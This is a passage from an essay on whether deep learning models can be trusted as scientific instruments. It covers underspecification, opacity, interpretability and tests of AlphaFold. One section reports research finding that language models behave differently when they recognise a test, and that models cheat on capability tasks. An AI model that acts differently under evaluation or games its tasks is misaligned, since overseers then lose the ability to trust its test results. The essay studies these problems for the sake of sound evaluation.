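Duede considers whether a record of success could justify trust in deep learning. He rejects the field's overall record as a justification because nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable network have failed, and because scientists judge a network by its own accuracy. They often measure that accuracy on shared tests called benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives examples from meteorology, medicine, materials science and sociology, and dates one of the oldest, the CASP challenge in protein structure prediction, to 1994.

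Duede thinks even an excellent test score is not enough by itself. Networks with equally good scores can behave very differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Many real quantities also have "fat tails", meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve, and a test may contain too few of them.

The seriousness of the second problem depends on how the test counts errors. Suppose a network's error is 1 unit in nearly every case but 10 million units in one case in a million. Its average error is about 11 units, but a test of 10,000 cases has a 1 per cent chance of including the extreme case, so almost every test would give an average of 1. If the test only counts outputs as right or wrong, one extreme case cannot distort the average in this way, and the statistical bound applies whatever the shape of the tails. The bound still does not cover cases unlike those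 in the test, and Duede argues that because the network is opaque, scientists can rarely say under what conditions it will fail.

### Physically and theoretically mediated instruments

Duede then asks whether scientists could trust networks the way they trust instruments. He divides instruments by the process that produces their output. A physically mediated instrument uses a physical process, such as the expansion of mercury. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron off an atom of gas. An electric field accelerates the electron until it frees another, and each of these frees more. Thirty doublings turn one electron into more than a billion, which produces a detectable pulse. As long as the voltage is high enough, this happens by physical necessity.

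Users of such an instrument need good reason to believe that a continuous physical process connects the thing observed to the reading, but they do not have to understand the process. Duede therefore thinks astronomers could justifiably trust an opaque telescope. Once they had tested it to find the conditions under which it worked consistently, the rest was "out of our hands", because the glass would bend light the same way whatever anyone believed about refraction. He also mentions litmus, which alchemists used to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

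His historical examples are less simple than he suggests. He cites Zik and Hon for Galileo's steady improvement of the telescope, but they argue that Galileo had a theory of how lenses work in combination. He also writes that mercury always expands at the same rate when heated, but Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures if they were made of different glass. Physical necessity made each thermometer's readings repeatable without making them correct.

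Duede's other category is the theoretically mediated instrument, which produces its output by following a procedure that people have designed. His main example is computer simulation. In principle a person could do the same calculation by hand, so the physics of the computer matters little. Users need to know what principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. For example, if a program guessed a double pendulum's future states at random, one lucky guess would not justify trusting it. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but Duede finds this acceptable because scientists can still examine its equations and the methods used to solve them.

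A neural network seems at first to be an instrument of this second kind. Scientists know how to program it and that it passes weighted sums from layer to layer. But they do not know what general principles the resulting calculation applies, or where those principles stop holding.

Duede accepts that networks would belong in this category if people could find such principles inside them. He sees no good reason to expect this, since the available methods mostly show how a network responds to particular inputs. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The methods may also be unreliable. Julius Adebayo and colleagues, whose 2018 work he cites, replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones and found that some methods gave nearly the same map as before. Wood had removed the prism in a similar test that discredited the N-ray spectrum.

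### Experts and the proposed new category

Duede argues that trust in experts is not a model for trust in neural networks either. A physicist who cannot follow a proof can still rely on a well-regarded mathematician's word that the theorem is true, because he knows that reviewers have checked the proof. Researchers can change a network's input and infer what it responds to. But even if the network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them directly, as they could a colleague's.

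This is a high standard for human experts. A radiologist may recognise tumours well without being able to say exactly which features she relied on, and colleagues may trust her mainly because of her record. The argument is more convincing for theorems than for skilled perception.

Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new category of justification, but he says little about what it would contain. His examples are techniques that apply scientific observation and experiment to the networks themselves, which he calls promising but not yet robust. In a footnote he acknowledges that people also use experiments to calibrate some physically mediated instruments, but he replies that networks are not such instruments because "They are mathematical functions." His claim that the category is new therefore depends heavily on denying that a physical process connects the world to a network's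 output.

### A camera in front of the network

Suppose a pathologist's microscope has a camera, and a trained network sorts the images into healthy and cancerous tissue. Light passes through the tissue and frees electrons in the camera's sensor. Circuits turn the charge into numbers, and a processor combines these with the network's fixed parameters to classify the image. A different slide would have produced different light and numbers, and perhaps a different classification. A continuous physical process thus leads from the tissue to the output, as Duede requires of a physically mediated instrument. He grants that physical processes run the computer, but holds that the output depends on the logic of the learned algorithm.

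Some ordinary instruments also rely on a fitted formula. Many digital thermometers measure the electrical resistance R of a small semiconductor bead, and a chip can convert this to an absolute temperature T with the equation

1/T = A + B ln R + C (ln R)³.

People find A, B and C by fitting the equation to readings at known temperatures. With typical values of 1.129 × 10⁻³, 2.341 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.775 × 10⁻⁸, a resistance of 10,000 ohms gives about 298 kelvin, or 25 °C. The chip calculates the thermometer's reading, but the reading still depends on the temperature of the room.

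Duede could answer that many networks have no sensor. A biologist can type in the sequence of a protein that has never existed, and AlphaFold2 will still return a structure. No physical process leads from that protein to the output, so the objection does not apply.

For networks that do have a sensor, he could apply his rule that each part of a mixed instrument needs its own kind of justification. The pathologist could then trust the camera as a physical instrument without also trusting the network. But under this rule, the thermometer's chip would need a separate justification too. It has one, because people have calibrated the bead, and semiconductor physics explains why its resistance varies with temperature roughly as the equation says. *Models* (2025) makes a related distinction, arguing that scientific models in general are cognitive instruments and not measuring instruments.

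He could also say that a causal chain is not enough. If someone replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, light would still pass through the tissue and the processor would still produce a result, but the result would be worthless. The network's value comes from the particular function that training produced, and a person with enough time could calculate the same function on paper.

This is true, but a badly ground lens also bends light by physical necessity. Galileo's contemporaries needed to test what they saw, and Duede himself says that users of an opaque instrument must establish its limits. The camera example therefore undermines his reason for separating networks with sensors from physical instruments. It does not show, however, that tests support the two equally well. A lens bends light from a tower and from Jupiter according to the same law, and that law also makes the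 image resemble the object. The processor does the same arithmetic on every slide, but no law makes that arithmetic give correct verdicts on tissue that another hospital has stained differently.

Žliobaitė regards learned models as measuring instruments but counts the training data as part of the measuring procedure. Two models trained on different data may therefore measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. On this view, a pathologist who wants to know what her instrument measures has to consider the slides it was trained on as well as the camera.

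### Opacity before machine learning

Boge and Grünke compare networks with instruments by asking what makes each opaque. Their examples come mainly from ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They add a stronger level, fundamental opacity, to Humphreys's two kinds of opacity. A process is fundamentally opaque if no agent of any nature could know everything relevant about it. They test for this with Laplace's demon, an imaginary mind like a human one but vastly more powerful. The demon could follow every line of a simulation's code and every step of a network's training, so neither process is fundamentally opaque.

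Simulations and neural networks are difficult for scientists to follow for different reasons. The ATLAS simulation combines many models from different branches of physics, and about 250,000 lines of its code are specific to simulation. Physicists can still learn a good deal about it because people wrote each part for a purpose, added some 70,000 lines of comments, and regularly test the parts separately and together. A trained network contains no record of how training produced its parameters.

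Boge and Grünke argue that opacity of this second kind is continuous with the opacity of measuring devices. When the ATLAS team installed a new innermost layer of sensors in 2014, they did not know its composition precisely enough. They used particles from collisions in 2015 to map its material, in enough detail to locate the capacitors mounted on the sensor modules. This reduced the uncertainty about how efficiently the detector reconstructs the paths of charged particles. Research into how networks work could similarly help physicists judge how far to trust them.

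In a later article, *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge adds that even manufacturers only partly understand how their instruments work. They rely partly on measurement, rules of thumb and practical experience, and combining parts from several makers adds uncertainty. Saunderson's photomultiplier tubes, whose output varied for reasons he could not explain, are an earlier example. But Saunderson knew that the tubes were supposed to turn light into current, and the ATLAS physicists knew they were looking for the positions of pieces of material. Researchers who study a network, by contrast, often do not know what a given part of it is supposed to do.

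### What the network has learned

Physicists also want to know which patterns in their data a network uses. Boge and Grünke describe a 2014 study in which Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks on 2.6 million simulated collisions to recognise signs of new particles. Simpler methods had usually worked best when physicists supplied calculated quantities, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. Deep networks did better using only quantities that the detector measures more or less directly. The physicists gained accuracy but knew less about which relationships the classification depended on.

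In 2018, the physicist Spencer Chang and two colleagues tried to find out what information such a network uses to tell collisions apart. They simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy particle and ordinary collisions that leave the same kinds of debris. They then reweighted the collisions so that a chosen quantity no longer helped to distinguish the two groups, and checked how well a network could still distinguish them. They scored the network on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

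In one version of the experiment, removing the information about mass lowered the score to about 0.5. In another, the score stayed above 0.6 until information about the angles at which the particles flew off was also removed. The network had therefore relied on mass and angle, which physicists would have used themselves.

This experiment resembles the comparison of bacteria prepared with and without a fixative, because the researchers changed one thing and looked for a change in the result. However, they had created the hypothetical particle themselves, so they knew which quantities to try. With real data and unknown physics, they might not think of the right quantity, and even if they did, the test would not give them a theory of the new particle. Boge and Grünke call this model-opacity and suggest that even Laplace's demon might be unable to overcome it.

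They do not think model-opacity is unique to machine learning either. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

λ = 364.6 nm × n²/(n² − 4).

Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres for n = 3 and 486 for n = 4. Balmer could not explain why it worked, and neither could physicists until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913. Boge and Grünke do consider it new that nobody can ask a network what physical intuition guided it. They warn that discoveries may become plentiful without any theory behind them.

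Boge now takes the stronger view that AI systems have a kind of opacity found nowhere else, because people do not know what information the systems extract from their data. The Balmer example supports this change. Physicists could not explain Balmer's formula, but they could read it, and Bohr could see that it depended on the squares of whole numbers. He could not have seen this in a neural network that predicted the same wavelengths equally well.

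## What changes when an instrument is fitted to data, 2020 to 2026

Balmer fitted his formula to four wavelengths of hydrogen light, and it then gave the correct value for a fifth, 397 nanometres, which he had not used. The formula has only one adjustable constant. A large neural network has millions or billions of parameters, so many different functions can match its training examples equally well but give different outputs for a new input. Several differences between learned models and older instruments follow from this.

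### Errors that follow the training examples

Suppose astronomers train a network to sort pictures of galaxies by type. It gets 0.5 per cent of a common type wrong and 60 per cent of a rare type, because the training examples included very few of the rare ones. The rare type also makes up only 0.1 per cent of the held-out test set, so the error rate in the test is

0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 60% ≈ 0.56%.

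The astronomers then use the network in a survey where the rare type makes up 20 per cent of the galaxies. The error rate there is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.4%.

The network is the same and the test was sound, but the test result held only for the first mixture of galaxies.

The astronomers could have caught this by scoring each type separately. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) includes this check among the "stress tests" that developers can add to the usual held-out test. A test of 10,000 pictures would contain about ten rare galaxies, and the network would get about six wrong. With only ten pictures, the true error rate could be anywhere from roughly 26 to 88 per cent, but that is enough to show a problem. The check works only for types that someone has thought to separate and that appear in the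 test.

Sometimes the whole test set shares a flaw with the training set. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they judged cancerous, so the markings were a good clue in the training pictures and in any test pictures collected the same way. Pictures of lesions that no doctor had yet examined would not have them.

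Physical instruments also become inaccurate outside some range, as Regnault's mercury thermometers did at high temperatures. But the physics that makes a thermometer work also indicates where it will fail, whereas where a network fails depends on which examples its developers happened to collect.

A network's confidence is a poor warning that its output may be wrong. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, reports that the usual confidence measure tends to become more overconfident as inputs move farther from the training distribution. Researchers have also made images that people cannot tell apart from correctly classified ones, but that a network misclassifies with more than 99 per cent confidence.

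A defender of learned models can reply that Galileo's telescope also showed Saturn wrongly with no sign of error. Scorzato himself finds that learned models and traditional scientific ones have basically the same kinds of main error sources: bad measurements, a wrong model or badly fitted parameters. They differ in degree, since a learned model usually has far more parameters to fit.

### Equally good models that disagree

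Every network trained on the inked pictures would probably make the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues described a different failure, in which networks trained the same way on the same data make different mistakes. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that score equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution.

For example, suppose f = ax₁ + bx₂ estimates a temperature from two sensors, and both sensors show the right answer in every training example. Any a and b that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. Because the sensors always agree, the learning rule changes a and b by equal amounts at each step, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Training that starts from a = 0.2 and b = 0 ends at a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, while training from a = −0.3 and b = 0.5 ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Both functions are perfect on any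 test in which the sensors agree. If one sensor later drifts, so that x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 20, the first function returns 14 and the second returns 19.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in full-sized networks for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting outcomes from health records. They changed only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters. In every application they tried, the held-out scores stayed about the same, but the stress-test results varied from one trained copy to another.

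*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines the common claim in medical imaging that a new method outperforms an old one. It cites an estimate that the risk of a false claim exceeds 5 per cent in 86 per cent of papers on classifying images. That estimate leaves out variation between random seeds, and the paper's simulations indicate that including it raises the amount of evidence a claim needs. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the study of underspecification to forecasting, where equally accurate models can predict different courses of events.

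Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a requirement that closely resembles Regnault's comparability. Take any two versions of a learned instrument, m₁ and m₂, that came from legitimate variants of the same training procedure. They should satisfy

m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the measured quantity keeps its meaning. She calls this measurement stability.

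To show that ordinary tests can miss a violation, she trained two models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical and environmental sensors, and tested them on later data. The models had similar average errors, their stated uncertainties were about equally good, and random noise in the inputs harmed them about equally. But the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

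Both models are linear, so anyone can read their coefficients, and the experiment therefore shows that the problem does not depend on opacity. The plotted differences are only a few tenths of a degree, and Žliobaitė chose the sensors for the demonstration, so the experiment does not show how large the problem is in practice.

Žliobaitė describes classical instruments, unlike learned models, as free of this ambiguity. Regnault's mercury thermometers did have it, but he could trace their disagreement to the glass. Two networks that differ only in their random seed have no comparable part to examine.

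She advises training several versions and treating their disagreement as a warning. This would expose the two-sensor functions as soon as the sensors diverged, but not the ink, because all the versions would have learned from the same marked pictures.

### Rare but serious errors

An average error rate also doesn't measure how serious individual errors are. If a police face-matching program is wrong once in 100,000 searches, a million searches would produce ten false suspects. Humphreys called such errors statistically insignificant but serious, and argued that even one can be reason enough to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable. If that is right, a good track record justifies less trust than reliabilists suppose.

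Durán accepted in 2025 that this is a real challenge, and set out conditions under which a user may keep trusting the algorithm. One condition separates bad luck from a systematic fault. If the program makes the same serious error when rerun under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic. This helps with random computing faults, but a trained network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all its serious errors would count as systematic.

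Durán allows users to suspend trust, rather than withdraw it, when errors are systematic. A face-recognition program that measures the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users can stop relying on it for masked faces and keep using it for uncovered ones. Because the developers chose the measurements, users can see that masks matter. If a network learned its features from data, users may not know which change in conditions should make them stop relying on it.

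A user must also give up a ground for trust when a better one defeats it. Durán's example is a network whose makers claimed it could recognise criminals from photographs with about 95 per cent accuracy. That score was almost the only evidence for the network, and nothing connected it with any account of what leads people to crime. Durán would replace the score with grounds that draw on social and psychological theories.

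In other cases nobody has thought of the necessary check. NarxCare, a program that American doctors use to assess the risk of drug misuse, flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán relies on doctors and other experts to question such a result, and acknowledges that this partly returns to human judgement.

He concedes that his conditions probably do not cover every case. He also replies that Humphreys expects too much if one serious error is enough to end trust in an algorithm, because every algorithm will eventually make one. This is fair, and it applies to physical instruments too. But after the Ariane 5 failure, investigators traced the fault to one number conversion, which engineers could correct. A neural network's wrong match usually cannot be traced to a single faulty line of code, and retraining the network to remove one error may change its other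 outputs.

### Detail that was not in the picture

In March 2023 a Reddit user tested a Samsung phone known for its detailed pictures of the Moon. The user shrank a picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it and displayed it on a computer screen in a dark room. The user then photographed the screen from across the room, and the phone's picture showed lunar detail that the displayed image lacked. In a later test with two blurred Moons side by side, the phone sharpened only one.

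Samsung explained that the camera software recognises the Moon, combines several exposures to reduce noise, and uses a trained network to enhance the details. Owners can switch the feature off. The company also said it was working to reduce confusion between photographs of the real Moon and photographs of a picture of it.

A simple formula shows how an output can come to depend on the training examples instead of the object. Suppose a program estimates the brightness of one patch of the Moon. The camera reads m, with a typical error of s. In the training pictures the patch has an average brightness of μ and varies by about t. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

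(t²m + s²μ) / (t² + s²).

Let μ be 80, t be 5 and the camera's reading be 50. If the camera is accurate, with s = 1, the estimate is about 51. If blur and noise raise s to 50, the estimate is 79.7, so the reading hardly affects it. The software in a phone is more complicated, but a network that fills in lost detail from examples behaves in roughly the same way.

The Moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so the added detail may well be in the right places. Someone who judges the phone by how often its pictures are accurate could call it reliable. But it would be a poor instrument for detecting changes on the Moon, because it might leave out a new crater or show one that had vanished. Sceptics in 1610 suspected that the telescope added things to the sky, but its two lenses contained no record of what the Moon looks like. Even the false lines that Abbe produced came from light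 that had passed through the specimen.

The Reddit user found the added detail by changing the object and checking whether the picture changed with it. Wood exposed N-rays in much the same way, by removing the prism. A scientist can test a network this way if she can supply an object whose true detail she knows, but not for an object that no longer exists.

Generative AI produces new images or text from patterns in its training examples, and archaeologists have begun to explore using it to reconstruct destroyed objects. Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, ask whether such a reconstruction is evidence or only a hypothesis that still needs testing. They argue that it can at least be higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about what the existing evidence supports, and that it may even be new evidence. The first claim is easier to accept. A reconstruction of a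 vase's missing half may summarise very well what thousands of similar vases suggest about that half, but if the vase was unusual, the reconstruction is likely to hide this.

### Measurement and inference in one step

A person who reads a thermometer normally gets a number first and then decides what it means. Žliobaitė argues in her essay on AI in science that learned instruments combine these steps. When a network estimates a physical property from an image, the distinction between patterns that matter and noise is already built into the estimate. Scientists used to make that distinction themselves, after the measurement. (The manuscript is dated January 2025, but it cites a page accessed in January 2026, and its archive entry is dated 18 January 2026.)

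Fitting an instrument to data changes the role of uncertainty. Uncertainty in a traditional instrument limits what someone may conclude from a reading, whereas doubts about a learned instrument's training data and model design affect whether its output measures the intended quantity at all. Žliobaitė adds that these kinds of uncertainty are familiar, but are now part of the measuring process.

As a result, the usual safeguards of calibration, replication and peer review become weaker. A calibration check on a learned instrument may hold only for data similar to those used in the check. Replication requires comparable instruments, but two systems with the same name may differ in their training data or latest update. Reviewers can examine the experiment and the reported scores, but often not the assumptions that training has built into the instrument.

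Users are also often far removed from the people who made those assumptions. Žliobaitė points to medical image analysis, where computer scientists do much of the development and doctors mainly label images and evaluate results. Other doctors later use the program without access to all of its training data. They may rely on a confidence score instead of their own judgement, as researchers have done with tests of statistical significance.

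Older instruments also mixed measurement with inference, more than this contrast suggests. Regnault corrected his readings for the air outside the bulb, and chemists who build a protein structure from NMR signals use the rules of chemistry to reject impossible shapes. But in both cases, someone could state the inference as a separate step and dispute it. Žliobaitė's argument is strongest where nobody can isolate the inference in this way and dispute it.

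### Where theory still enters

Scorzato rejects the claim, made by some writers, that learning from large amounts of data makes theory unnecessary, because infinitely many models fit any finite set of data. For any prediction someone wants, at least one of these models makes it, so the data alone are not enough to choose between the models. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, also denies that machine learning offers inference without theory, and traces the idea to an untenable picture of scientific objectivity.

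This leaves open how much a learned model depends on theories of its particular subject, such as biology. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, separate the building of a model from its use. They compare learned models with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into those who can catch a disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered or died (R):

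dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − γI, dR/dt = γI.

Here β is the rate at which the disease spreads and γ the rate at which infected people recover or die. The modellers base each term on a belief about epidemics. For instance, they include no term that returns people from R to S, because they assume that recovery brings immunity. They use data only to estimate β and γ.

The builders of a neural network need no such beliefs. They can use the same type of network, loss and learning algorithm to tell cats from dogs as to tell moles from melanomas. Termine and colleagues call these parts theory-indifferent, meaning that they do not require knowledge of the subject. Builders sometimes use such knowledge anyway, and Termine and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example.

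They see the same shift in predicting psychiatric disorders from brain scans. Researchers used to choose features such as the thickness of the cortex because neuroscience suggested they mattered. Newer networks take the raw image and form their own features from weighted sums over small patches, and these features may have no clear meaning to a neuroscientist.

Theory still enters the model through the data. Curators of biological databases sort and label entries using biologists' terms, and a model trained on those entries learns those categories. Termine and colleagues call this theory-infection, and compare it to an infection without symptoms because the theory plays no visible part in training.

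Such an infection could do harm if the theory were wrong. Suppose someone in 1970 had trained a network on electron microscope pictures in which experts had outlined mesosomes. The network might have found mesosomes very accurately in new pictures from the same laboratories, but no one could have told from its test score that the fixative had produced the mesosomes.

Scientists need theory again when they want to use a finished model for more than prediction. Termine and colleagues describe a program from 2011 that took 51 numbers about a mutation and predicted whether it causes cancer. Its makers compared the results with a standard catalogue of biological processes. Mutations that the program linked to cancer tended to involve processes such as growth, which experiments had already connected with the disease. Biologists could use the comparison to describe what the program had picked up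 in terms they understood, but, as Termine and colleagues stress, it did not show that the program was reliable. This kind of check also favours results that fit what biologists already believe, so a correct but surprising result would do badly.

### Whether a theory can arrive late

Astronomers used the telescope before Kepler explained how it worked, and microscopists used the microscope for two centuries before Abbe explained it. Perhaps scientists can likewise trust learned models based on tests for now and expect an explanation later. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, are trying to provide one.

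In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an easier-to-interpret substitute for parts of the network and traced which of the substitute's elements contributed to an answer. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate element that stood for Texas. After they replaced it with the corresponding element for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento.

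They also traced how the network adds two small numbers. One path estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When a prompt asked how the network had found the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was not the process the researchers had traced. They reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

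An explanation of one network may also fail to apply to another that performs equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes models that disagree about individual cases from models that agree but rely on different evidence. The second situation does not arise in optics, because the same law of refraction explains every glass lens. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concludes that predicting how a model will behave in new settings requires studying the structure it has learned as well as its scores. It also quotes the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's warning that the parameters alone may not show whether a model has learned what its designer intended, because their roles are not unique.

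Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a network would leave a gap. They describe a chain,

f ← h ← g,

in which f is the real process, h is a model trained to predict its outcomes, and g is an explanation of the model. The model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes of f. The explanation is faithful if it correctly describes h. Neither check compares the way h works with the way f works, so improving both to perfection would still not show that the two work alike.

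Suppose a network always predicts storms correctly from barometer readings, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on a falling needle. Someone who concluded that the falling needle causes storms would be wrong, and could find this out by pushing the needle down on a calm day. Further study of the network could not replace this experiment, because the experiment acts on the barometer and not on the network.

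Oh and Jin apply the argument to detailed accounts of a network's internal steps and to simpler methods that highlight important inputs. They accept that a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work. Even then, scientists need support from outside the chain, such as an independent theory, evidence from similar systems whose structure they know, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. They leave open how much outside support is enough.

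Their conclusion weakens the comparison with instruments less than it may seem to. A theory of the telescope has to explain how the telescope produces its output and when it fails, but not why Jupiter has moons. A faithful account of a network can help explain the same things about the network. If it shows that a network for assessing skin lesions relies on ink marks on the skin, doctors know not to trust the network on unmarked skin.

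But the account of the network is only half of such a theory. Doctors also need to know that other doctors drew the ink, which is a fact about clinics. Optics covers both halves because it describes the light that leaves the object and what the lens does to it. For a learned model, someone has to recognise each feature the model uses and then separately explain what produces it.

### Devices that behave differently under test

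Calibration assumes that an instrument will respond in use as it did under test, and there is no reason to doubt this of a mercury thermometer. A language model's input is the whole prompt, which may contain signs of a test, such as an artificial story or an unusually neat problem. If training has made the output depend on those signs, a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use. This can happen without any intention on the model's part, since it only requires a function that returns different outputs for different inputs.

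In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported evidence of such a dependence. After they trained language models not to break rules covertly, covert rule-breaking became much rarer in their tests. But statements that the situation was a test also became more common in the models' written reasoning. When the researchers altered how far the models treated the situation as a test in their reasoning, the rate of covert rule-breaking changed too. Part of the improvement may therefore be limited to situations that look like tests.

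A test can also fail because a model scores well by cheating. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not remove the difference, because the evaluators first have to decide what counts as completing a task.

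Ordinary machines can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and investigators could then look for the instructions that caused it. In a language model, whatever causes the different behaviour may be spread over many parameters that nobody wrote.

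The problem is less pressing for many scientific networks. A network that sorts microscope slides receives only an image, with no text to indicate that someone is testing it. Its developers still have to make sure that the test slides do not differ from everyday ones in other ways, such as the scanner used. For language models, evaluators can mix test cases into ordinary work and remove signs that distinguish them.

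## Learned models at work in science, 2020 to 2026

Scientists now use learned models for work that once needed a laboratory measurement, a human observer or a hand-written program. Three uses are documented well enough to test the comparison with instruments: predicting protein shapes, finding asteroids in old telescope images, and imaging a black hole. In each case, people checked some of the output against answers they had reached another way and accepted the rest without that check.

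### AlphaFold2 and the blind test of 2020

To measure a protein's structure, a laboratory has to purify the protein and then either crystallize it, dissolve it for NMR, or freeze it for an electron microscope. This can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, held about 170,000 measured structures in 2020, according to Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2024).

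AlphaFold2 calculates a protein's structure instead of measuring it. It starts from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, the amino acids there probably touch when the protein folds.

The most important test was the CASP competition of 2020. Its organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. Entrants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. The main score is

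GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 0.1 nanometres of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 0.2 nanometres, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 80, 95, 98 and 100 scores about 93. AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best entrant's was about 0.28.

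This was a stricter test than an ordinary held-out set because the developers could not have seen the answers. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* attributes much of the method's wide adoption to such testing. But the competition included only proteins that some laboratory had managed to measure. Many proteins contain long stretches with no fixed shape, and a good score is little evidence of how well the method handles those. AlphaFold's database later grew to more than 200 million predictions, roughly a thousand for every measured structure.

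### The confidence score and the crystals

AlphaFold2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances to neighbouring atoms would match a measured structure. The developers fitted this estimate to data too, so it needs testing as much as the predicted structure does.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaFold's predictions and the structures deposited by crystallographers against X-ray data. An X-ray experiment yields a map of the electrons in a crystal, and a crystallographer then fits a structure to the map. The team compared 102 predictions with maps made without the deposited structures, so that earlier interpretations could not influence the comparison. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56 and the deposited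 structures 0.86.

Errors were larger where the confidence score was lower. Amino acids with a score above 90 had a typical error of 0.06 nanometres, about twice that of a good experimental structure. But about 10 per cent of them were wrong by more than 0.2 nanometres, which is enough to break a contact between a protein and a drug. If errors this large were independent, a binding site with ten high-confidence amino acids would be free of them 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The actual share is higher because whole loops of the chain shift together.

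The team concluded that the predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) also argue, in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, that experiments are still needed, but their opinion is not fully independent because Read worked on both publications.

Crystallographers also test predictions by using them. An X-ray detector records the strength of each diffracted beam but not its phase, the position of its wave crests, and both are needed to map the electron density in the crystal. Crystallographers can borrow approximate phases from a similar structure, but the attempt usually fails if that structure is badly wrong. *AlphaFold two years on* lists successes with AlphaFold predictions, including some where every model derived from the Protein Data Bank had failed and one where the protein had a new kind of fold. Crystallographers then use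 the measured beams to correct the prediction that helped to interpret them, another case of Chang's epistemic iteration.

### Removing a binding site

Newer models predict how a protein and a small molecule, or ligand, fit together. Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested four of them, including AlphaFold3, on the enzyme CDK2 and its ligand ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. For the natural enzyme, all four put ATP in the right place. AlphaFold3 had the smallest error, 0.02 nanometres, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom the largest, 0.22.

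The researchers then replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one. This removed nearly all the contacts that hold ATP, including several positive charges that attract its negatively charged end. All four models still predicted that ATP would bind in the same way. AlphaFold3's placement became less precise and another model moved part of the ATP slightly, but most of the predictions looked as if the missing charges were still there. Masters and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are overfitted to this pair of molecules, meaning that they reproduce familiar examples instead of responding to the chemistry.

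As with Wood's prism, the result remained after its supposed cause was removed. This test is less decisive than Wood's in one respect, because a model of this kind has to put the ligand somewhere in the structure even if it does not bind, though it could have put ATP in a different place. The related sequences may explain part of the failure, since a search with the altered sequence still finds CDK2's relatives, whose binding sites are intact.

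A blind test on natural proteins could not have revealed this fault. Evolution has kept the binding site in nearly every version of the enzyme, so a model that has learned only that this family binds ATP there scores as well as one that has learned why. The difference matters to people who design new proteins or want to know whether a mutation stops a drug from working.

*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* later reported a similar fault in predictions of a protein's own fold. The predicted fold stays the same after sequence changes that should disrupt it. The paper also reports failures of the confidence scores. *AlphaInterp* examines AlphaFold3's internals to find out how evolutionary information shapes its predictions. If the model mostly matches patterns from its training examples, the many design tools built on it may share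 its limits.

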